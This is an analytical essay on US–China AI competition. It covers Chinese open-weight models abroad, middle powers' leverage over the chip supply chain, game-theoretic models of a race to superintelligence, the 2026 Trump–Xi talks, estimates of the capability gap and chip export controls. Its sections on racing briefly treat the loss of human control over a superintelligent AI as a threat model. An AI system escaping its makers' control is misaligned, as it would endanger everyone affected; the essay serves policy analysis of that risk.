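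AI therefore weakens Ding's claim about skills more than his claim that institutions change slowly. It may also change which country benefits. If a company can rent the equivalent of a thousand engineers from a data center, computing power can replace much of what engineering schools used to provide, and the United States has more computing power. A poor country could rent them too, if an American or Chinese company was willing to sell. Most of Ding's reasons for expecting a slow transition would disappear only if AI could build and run factories with little human help.

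### Chinese models abroad

Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, found that new Chinese models made up about 17 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025. China led for the first time, with American developers at 15.8 percent.

Four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese, according to Graylin in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. OpenRouter lets developers switch easily between models from different companies, so it attracts people who shop around on price. Its rankings don't include the many large businesses that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use, because one company can download a model many times, or download it once and serve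 millions of people. Neither figure shows China's share of global AI use, which nobody has measured well.

Still, Chinese models have some customers that one might expect to buy American. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, because it was good, fast and cheap. A month later Singapore's national AI program released a model for Southeast Asian languages built on Qwen. DeepSeek does best where American companies are absent. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56 percent of the market in Belarus and 43 percent in Russia, and that its use in Africa was two to four times higher than in other regions.

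It is less clear how much power this gives Beijing. A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever China does, whereas an American company can cut off access to its cloud service. That makes Chinese models attractive to governments that worry about depending on Washington, but it gives China less leverage over them. Drexel is more concerned about values, because Chinese rules require models to uphold "core socialist values". He fears that authoritarian AI will spread around the world because it is cheaper than slightly better American products.

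In response, Trump ordered the Commerce Department in July 2025 to support groups of American companies that would export chips, data centers, cloud services, models and applications as a package. David Sacks said the United States is winning if 80 percent of the world uses American technology, and losing if 80 percent uses Chinese technology. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* reports that he also cited the AI race to justify selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to a leading AI company in each country.

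These customers are very rich, but Kahl and Mitre complain that American policy leaves investment to the market, which neglects much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They want government-backed finance for poorer countries. Graylin notes that China plans to export a full package of its own. China will struggle to supply the hardware for now because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, but Chinese models don't need Chinese hardware. A company in Brazil can run Qwen on Nvidia chips in an American cloud. Sacks's test gives no clear result for that company. If such combinations become normal, the result would look much like the order that Kahl predicts.

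### What the middle powers control

So far all this describes a world with two AI powers. The multipolar claim needs at least one more. Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar", and by his figures the United States and China together have about 90 percent of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters. But he reports that middle powers hope to gain an advantage in some part of the supply chain, and several already have one:

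| Middle power | What it controls | Where it depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips; a market of about 450 million people | AI chips, cloud services and most frontier models |
| Japan | Light-sensitive chemicals, silicon wafers and coating machines for chipmaking | AI chips and most frontier models |
| South Korea | Most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need | Foreign chip designers and chip-making tools |
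| Gulf states | Cheap energy and large investment funds | American permission to import advanced chips |
| India | A very large number of engineers and AI users | Imported chips and mostly foreign models |

A country that controls an essential part can threaten others, but carrying out the threat can also harm that country. In 2019, during a dispute about wartime forced labor, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three materials used to make chips and displays. South Korean companies kept producing, found other suppliers and developed substitutes at home. Japan kept most of its market, but its customers had a reason to depend on it less.

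Europe's main source of leverage is ASML, but Washington has strongly influenced how Europe uses it. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, largely because of American pressure. The machines also contain American technology, which gives Washington legal ways to restrict their sale. The Gulf states have even less freedom to act independently of Washington. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, G42 had to remove Chinese equipment and sell its Chinese investments.

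Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, concludes that no country except the United States or China can realistically secure every layer of AI for itself, however much it spends. Oil has many sellers, but some layers of AI have only one or two suppliers. Other countries can only choose whom to depend on and negotiate the terms, which Späth calls "managed dependency". UDLAP's *How U.S.-Chinese Competition Could Leave Most Countries Behind*, a summary of a Foreign Affairs article by Sam Winter-Levy and Anton Leicht, lists similar options: aligning with one side, playing the two against each other, or paying heavily for more independence.

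Späth also shows how much a country can do without its own frontier models. Ukraine has more than 200 companies that help make AI-powered drones, and in April 2026 its army captured an enemy position using only unmanned machines. But Ukraine relies on software from Palantir, an American company, to combine its intelligence. Späth thinks middle powers can manage without their own frontier models because open models usually catch up with the frontier within months. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so this pattern depends partly on decisions made in China, and it might not continue during an intelligence explosion.

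Späth disagrees with Kahl about the United States and China. He thinks the two are in a race in which first place matters, and that only the other countries are competing for something different.

AI companies also hold power outside the two governments. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, Segal notes, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into nondefense AI research in the following fiscal year. Companies could set technical standards or cut a weak state off from their models. But they still need governments to grant permits, enforce contracts and protect their data centers, so it is hard to call them poles.

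By Lind's thresholds, none of the states in the table is a great power. For now they are bargainers, though some are strong ones. The European Union would probably qualify as a great power if it were one country, because its economy is larger than China's at market exchange rates and its members' combined defense budgets roughly equal China's. But 27 governments decide how to spend the money.

### Brooks and Wohlforth against multipolarity

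Brooks and Wohlforth made the best-known case against multipolarity in their 2023 Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of Multipolarity*. They accept that the United States is less dominant than it was twenty years ago and describe the present system as partial unipolarity. They think a multipolar world needs three or more states of roughly similar strength at the top, and they see no candidate for third place. In their view, even China is further behind than its GDP suggests, because it cannot project military power around the world and earns little from advanced technology. They put American companies' share of profits in high-technology industries at 53 percent and Chinese companies' share at 6 percent.

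Brooks and Wohlforth also argue that no third state today is strong enough to upset the balance of power by changing sides. In the multipolar Europe of earlier centuries, a single great power could do that, so governments worried constantly about who might defect.

Ashford and Cooper answered that October in Foreign Policy with *Yes, the World Is Multipolar*. They argue that poles need not be equal, and the great powers of the past rarely were. Most historians count Austria-Hungary and Italy among Europe's great powers before 1914, though both were much weaker than Germany. Ashford and Cooper can also point out that countries other than the United States and China produce well over half of the world's economic output. Lind and Shifrinson make a different objection, that China is already strong enough to have ended unipolarity.

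Lind and Shifrinson seem right about China, but Brooks and Wohlforth are more convincing about the rest. The world economy can have many large members even if two countries have nearly all the computing power for AI. China is one of the two main obstacles to a multipolar AI industry, although its government officially favors a multipolar world.

Chip-making is an exception to their argument about alliances. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could greatly narrow the gap in computing power between the United States and China if they sold China everything it wanted. None of them would become a pole, but Washington has to worry about their choices much as the great powers of old Europe worried about their allies.

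## The case that racing for superiority defeats itself

People who expect two lasting AI powers usually doubt that AI will give anyone a decisive advantage. Other critics of racing accept, for the sake of argument, that it might. They think the prospect of such an advantage makes a race more dangerous, because it gives the rival a reason to attack and both sides a reason to neglect safety.

### The Manhattan trap

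In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) start from two beliefs that any case for racing to superintelligence depends on. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which against a nuclear power means being able to prevent retaliation. The second is that governments understand this and act mainly to survive. Katzke and Futerman ask what would follow if both beliefs were true, without arguing that either is.

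If both are true, China would have a strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeded, because afterwards nothing could deter the United States. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but Beijing might hope that a smaller attack, such as a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centers and chip factories, would not escalate. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that fell behind regularly went to war, though the players risked nothing by fighting.

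They see three ways for the United States to race without much danger of war, and a problem with each:

- China might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
- Washington might keep its project secret. But the project would need enormous amounts of electricity and chips, as well as many researchers, so China would probably notice.
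- China might expect to win the race itself. But then the race would be so close that neither country could afford to slow down for safety.

Spying adds another dilemma. If China can steal American research, the United States gains no lasting lead, but if China can't, it has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that if the case for racing is right, losing control of the AI would be both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat any rival's army could also defeat its maker's. And one country would probably get that far ahead only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to check that methods of control still worked. Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the system might gain enough power to end American democracy.

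The argument works best against Aschenbrenner, who holds both beliefs. It has little force against David Sacks, who mainly wants the world to use American technology. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

The danger of racing also does not prove that a country should hold back. Katzke and Futerman give the example of American leaders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If these leaders consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they will build their own. The case for American restraint depends on whether it would make Chinese restraint more likely.

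### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues made a similar case that depends less on governments' foresight. The simplest of the three risks they describe is that the United States might lose the race. They don't think China is clearly racing to superintelligence yet, so by starting a race, Washington could create the competitor that overtakes it.

They attribute the risk of war largely to misjudgment. Governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, and tests of those capabilities are often misleading. Two countries could both expect to win a war, or one could enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. A race might also encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

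Rendall and colleagues doubt that any state would deliberately start a preventive war, partly because many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Those leaders could also ignore the risk of losing control of it. A race would add to that risk by leaving less time for safety research and making it harder for the two countries to work on safety together. The least cautious developer could then decide the outcome for everyone.

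They also question Aschenbrenner's hope that a lead would bring safety. For that to happen, China would have to refrain from attacking while it fell behind, and Washington would have to use its lead to work on safety, which they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing. That may be slightly harsh, since the White House's September accord encouraged some safety measures, but the accord is voluntary.

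Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a country that drops its safety rules to go faster gains a lead that may last only months, and gives its rivals a reason to drop theirs too. Everyone then faces more danger for little gain.

### A race worked out as a game

A simple game shows when two sensible governments would race. Each chooses whether to race or hold back without knowing the other's choice. A country scores 10 for winning alone, 6 if both hold back, and −5 for losing. If there is a catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI, both score −100.

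Suppose first that racing carries no risk of catastrophe. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5. Racing is then always the better choice, because it brings 10 instead of 6 if the rival holds back and 2.5 instead of −5 if the rival races. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and expect 2.5 each, although each would get 6 if both held back.

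Now suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if one country races and 10 percent if both do:

- A country that races alone gets 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5.
- A country that holds back while its rival races gets 0.95 × (−5) + 0.05 × (−100) = −9.75.
- If both race, each gets 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × (−100) = −7.75.

| Risk of catastrophe | Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
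| None | Hold back | 6 | −5 |
| None | Race | 10 | 2.5 |
| 5% or 10% | Hold back | 6 | −9.75 |
| 5% or 10% | Race | 4.5 | −7.75 |

With these risks, a country should hold back if its rival does, because 6 is better than 4.5, but race if its rival races, because −7.75 is better than −9.75. If both countries hold back or both race, the outcome is stable, since neither would gain by changing course alone. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma.

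Two governments could therefore agree that a race would be a disaster and still race, because each expects the other to. With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 57 percent likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, which are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for being left behind, would lower that threshold to 11 percent.

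Verification can make up for a lack of trust. Suppose each country has an even chance of catching a secret race early enough to join it without falling behind. The expected payoff from cheating is then about −1.6, halfway between 4.5 and −7.75, and being cheated does slightly less harm than before. To choose restraint, a country needs to be only about 12 percent confident that the other will hold back, down from 57 percent. Even with no risk of catastrophe, a 54 percent chance of catching a cheat in time would be enough to make restraint the best reply to restraint.

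The result also depends on how dangerous each government thinks racing is. If the risk of losing control when only one country raced were below about 3.6 percent, a country would race even against a rival it fully trusted. If the risk were above about 12 percent when both raced, and still 5 percent when only one did, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. Disagreements about the risk of losing control can therefore matter as much as distrust.

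### How RAND's model compares

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a similar model at RAND. In theirs, one of the two countries is certain to develop AGI, so restraint means developing it carefully instead of stopping. The first to develop it receives A and the other receives B. A careful country has a probability x, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

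Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If the gain is more than the shared cost, c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, joint caution and a joint race are both stable. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. Both countries then accelerate if the shared cost is 2, but if it is 3, they can both be careful as long as each trusts the other.

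In RAND's model, a second racer adds no danger, so once one country accelerates, the other should always accelerate too. This assumption probably makes a race look slightly harder to escape than it is. The model also assumes that both countries value the outcomes equally and agree about the risks, which is probably too optimistic.

The RAND researchers also studied a version in which countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives and meanwhile benefit from ordinary AI. When AGI seems distant, those benefits can make caution worthwhile. As it gets closer, the prize for winning matters more, so restraint could collapse just when the countries need it most, unless they fear the danger more than they want the prize. A later RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that build up over time and finds that these could also create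 conditions for cooperation.

Both RAND's main model and the game above treat the countries as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one to be ahead and assume a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing. They find the pressure to race strongest when the two are nearly level, because cutting a few corners could then decide who wins. A country that is well ahead may prefer to pause, but the one behind may keep racing in the hope of catching up. This partly supports Amodei's wish for a comfortable lead, though such a lead would not make China slow down too. Roussel and colleagues see little room for a joint moratorium today, but they think that room is growing as more people fear losing control of AI.

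### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the threat of attack to prevent a race. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with secret cyberattacks on the computers training the model and, if those failed, bomb the data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this threat to deter any country from trying.

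Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already describes the situation between the AI powers, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* calls a rival close to superintelligence a national security emergency that might lead other countries to threaten sabotage. In the game above, reliable sabotage would remove the reason to race alone, because the racer would never get the payoff of 10.

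One objection is that threatening sabotage wouldn't work. An intelligence explosion might show few signs outside a data center, whereas satellites can detect a missile launch. There is also no agreed line between improving a commercial model and trying to dominate the world. Even a successful attack might only delay a developer that kept copies of its model elsewhere. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their reply to the proposal "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Rendall and colleagues cite that reply and also find it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough.

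Another objection is that the threat of sabotage would make war more likely. If sabotage worked, each country would have a reason to use it early, perhaps against projects that posed no danger. The victim might retaliate, or a country might mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. Both countries would also want to hide and protect their data centers, which would make an agreement harder to verify.

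In a RAND study of preventive attack, Burdette and Demelash conclude that such a war is unlikely. This weakens the Manhattan trap argument, because a country could probably race without provoking an attack. It also makes threats to bomb data centers less believable, and deterrence by sabotage partly depends on those threats. Burdette and Demelash see a greater danger of attack from a country that already has AGI, perhaps because it would know what AGI was worth and might have better weapons. Winning the race might therefore create a new danger of war, as the winner tried to stop everyone else from catching up.

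Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in the collection from Perry World House, arguing that faster development of AGI could make the world more stable by bringing clarity. If uncertainty makes governments nervous, shortening it might be safer. But going faster would leave less time to learn how to control the AI, so the case for speed is strongest for people who think the risk of losing control is small. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead recommend cooperation and careful deterrence in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

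### Why Taiwan is the likeliest flashpoint

If competition over AI did lead to war, the war would most likely start over Taiwan. Beijing claims the island and has not ruled out using force, so a crisis could begin there for reasons unrelated to AI. Taiwan also manufactures and packages most of the world's AI chips, as *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes. A blockade could therefore cut off most of America's supply of new AI chips without an attack on American soil. Beijing might consider a blockade much less likely to bring nuclear retaliation than bombing data centers in Texas.

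Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Export controls may add to that danger. They already keep China from buying the best chips made in Taiwan, so if the factories there stopped, China's AI industry would lose less than America's.

An attack would still be a poor way to win the race. China would lose a great deal of trade and might have to fight the United States. It couldn't expect to capture working factories, because they depend on foreign machines, parts and chemicals. American companies would also keep the chips they already had. Beijing would be most tempted if it believed the next year's chips would decide the race. New chip factories in the United States should eventually reduce this danger, but Beijing might see its leverage shrinking while they are being built.

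### The reply that China would race anyway

Opponents of a pause often argue that China would continue whatever the United States did. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and pointed to Alibaba's plans for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. Another opponent, quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, thinks any treaty would be "near-impossible to enforce".

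The game partly supports them. If China is certain to race, the United States gets a payoff of −7.75 by racing and −9.75 by holding back. At least with these numbers, that is a good argument against pausing alone, but not against offering to hold back if China does. The argument also assumes that American behavior has no effect on China's, whereas Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of a race could persuade Beijing to join one.

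The doubts about verification are harder to answer. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful because inspections have tended to work when a weapon was easy to tell apart from civilian goods and had little role in the economy. They expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. That expectation now looks like the weakest part of their case, because AI companies sell models that also help to build the next generation of AI. An inspector might struggle to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary business.

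Inspectors could more easily count chips and measure how much electricity large data centers use. These checks might work for some years, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspections could also reveal commercial secrets or show a rival where to strike.

Rendall and colleagues therefore put more hope in joint research on safety. It could help even if every other agreement failed, because whichever country reached superintelligence first would know more about controlling it. The game also gives some reason for hope, since imperfect monitoring can work if it makes cheating a bad bet for as long as the agreement needs to last.

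### What the talks of 2026 produced

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 but put little about AI in writing. After their May summit in Beijing, Trump told reporters they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", and when asked which ones, he replied "Standard guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology issues. But The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports that a Chinese spokesman confirmed the leaders had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI.

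Both governments published the two commitments from the September summit in Washington, a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American text refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese text to AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American wording doesn't mean that China agreed to talks on superintelligence in the stricter sense. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

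Accounts of what the November summit in Shenzhen achieved rely more on officials' statements. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

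Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this agreement would work. It would go well beyond the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and would be much harder to check.

Trump and Xi also still disagree about regulation. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global rules for AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They took much the same positions in September, when Xi wanted AI kept "under human control" and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

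The incident channel could still be useful if it kept one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. But neither September commitment limits what the two countries may build or gives either country a way to check whether the other is racing.

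## How far ahead the United States is

A country with a large lead in AI can slow down for safety with less fear of being overtaken than one nearly level with its rival, so much of the argument about racing depends on how large the American lead is. Estimates of the lead in models range from a few weeks to a year, depending on who measures it and how. The lead in computing power is much larger.

### Turning test scores into months

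The difference between two test scores means little by itself. In a 2026 US government comparison, the best American model scored 99 percent on a mathematics contest and the best Chinese model scored 96. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language, the same two models scored 78 and 44.

For this reason analysts usually convert scores into time, asking how long ago the best American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does today. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, is a forecast and much less certain.

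From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. Epoch combines many tests into a single index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model so far and finds the last date when the leading American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, so the gap then was 14 months.

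A gap in months can also hide a large gap in ability. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models were on average four months and eight index points behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. But the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, Epoch AI estimates, so eight points is nearly seven months of progress at the usual pace. The two figures differ because new models arrive in jumps. Just after a big American release, a Chinese model may match what was the best model a few weeks earlier and still be far below the new one. (Not all open-weight models are Chinese, but nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.)

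### Why the estimates for 2026 differ

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. It assumes that the chance of a model solving a task is 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then finds the scores that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests.

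By this method, DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5 from August 2025, which put it eight months behind. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, had roughly twelve times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months.

The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on public science and mathematics questions, but scored 44 percent to Opus's 60 on a software test that CAISI had never published. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and public questions can end up in its training data, so public scores may make Chinese models look closer than they are. American developers can also tune their models this way, but the leading Chinese model's performance dropped more on the private tests. CAISI committed to its tests before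 it saw any results, so it couldn't pick the ones that favored American models.

Two months later the gap looked smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model from June was six months behind overall, matching GPT-5.2 from December, and four months behind on cyber tasks, matching Opus 4.6 from February. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the model four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models it had tested in 2025.

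Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Shockwave* (2026) reported that it scored 57 on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, just behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had come out five weeks before K3. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded China had "caught up in frontier AI". Interconnects' *Kimi K3* more cautiously suggested that the United States was still three to five months ahead.

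Kimi K3 did much worse when the British and American institutes tested it on hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts, while the strongest American models did so about 20 times. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It is therefore reasonable to say that China had caught up in building websites but not in cybersecurity.

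By the autumn Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the model was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

| Source | Chinese or open-weight models | What the tests cover | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023–2025 | Broad index | 7 on average |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight models, January–May 2026 | Broad index | 4 on average |
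| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall / cyber | 6 / 4 |
| Interconnects | Kimi K3, July 2026 | General judgment | 3–5 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |

Some sources give the gap as a percentage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap as closed "almost completely", and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts Stanford's figure at 2.7 percent. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of about 3 percent, "the lowest on record", although Stanford's figure had already been lower. Such percentages are a poor guide to how much more difficult a task the better model can do.

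### Models that nobody outside can test

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but American companies often wait months to release their strongest ones publicly. Anthropic reportedly had its Mythos model in February 2026, gave selected organizations a preview in April and released a model of the same class to the public only in June. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* argues that the gap was under two months based on public models, but about six months when Mythos was counted. By the same reasoning, Kimi K3 was perhaps five months behind Anthropic in July, rather than the five weeks suggested by public models.

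Chinese companies may be holding models back too, but they seem to release them sooner after training, partly because openness is how they attract users. But Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. If it did, outsiders would know much less about how close China was to the United States.

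Almost everyone who publishes an estimate has a reason to want a particular answer. gleech points out that some Americans exaggerate how capable Chinese models are to prevent regulation at home, while others do it to promote regulation abroad. Even analysts with little to gain disagree widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a range of 3 to 12 months for the American lead, according to 虎嗅网.

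Publicly available American models were probably about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones for most of 2026, and several months further ahead if unreleased models are counted. This public lead is much smaller than the 14 months of early 2024, and it narrowed further until July. The trend since then is less clear. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

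### The lead in computing power

Segal's figures of 75 percent of computing power for the United States and 15 percent for China date from May 2025. They rely on public records of individual clusters, so they miss unreported ones. The American share is probably still around 70 percent or more. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power unless sellers have to identify their customers.

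Satellite pictures of single sites give more recent evidence. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. In "What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap" (November 2026), Epoch AI found that the site has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

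The largest AI data center in the world reached about 80,000 H100s in August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Horinger reached that size two years later, in August 2026, while China's models were only months behind.

The record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months. China's Horinger site kept pace between June 2025 and August 2026, growing fourfold, but Epoch AI expects it to reach only 141,000 H100s by early 2028. If the record kept doubling at the same rate, it would grow about sixfold by then. One site doesn't show China's total capacity, since the country has many other data centers and could connect several of them, but the gap between the largest sites seems to be widening.

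### Why China cannot make enough chips

China has plenty of electricity for larger data centers but too few chips to put in them. The shortage begins with lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. China can't buy them, so its factories use older machines that print with 193-nanometer light. These can still print fairly advanced circuits if the factory exposes each layer several times, but every extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error.

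Errors reduce the yield, which is the share of finished chips that work. In a common simple model, the yield is e^(−A × D), where A is the area of the chip and D is the average number of defects per square centimeter. AI chips are unusually large. As a hypothetical example, a chip of 6.5 square centimeters would have a yield of about 52 percent with 0.1 defects per square centimeter and about 27 percent with 0.2, so doubling the defects would roughly halve the number of good chips from the same factory.

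A working processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. South Korean companies make most of it, and Washington restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Memory supply is now the tightest limit on Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, though the gap should narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese memory makers expand.

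Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times in 2026 to 9 times in 2028, because Huawei remains stuck with older manufacturing processes. Multiplying that advantage by the gap in memory supply gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. Huawei would therefore rise from roughly half a percent of Nvidia's output to 1 percent. In the forecast that Anthropic cites, Huawei's share starts higher but falls, and Huawei is still far behind. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

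Huawei hopes to make up for its older manufacturing technology by stacking circuits vertically, but the first Ascend chip built this way isn't due until 2030. Software is another problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, which is why Chinese developers prefer to train models on Western chips when they can get them.

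### What the export controls have covered

The October 2022 controls barred sales to China of chips that both computed very fast and exchanged data with other chips very fast. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was nearly as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly, and sold it to China legally. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on H800s. Washington banned H800 sales to China in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20.

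Policy then changed several times. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. By then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In December Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue.

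The rule that followed in January 2026 still required a license for chips about as powerful as the H200, but officials would consider each application instead of refusing by default. The rule capped the number of chips sent to China at half the number sold in the United States, and required testing in the United States before shipment. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. In November 2026 the US government tightened chip export limits again, just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

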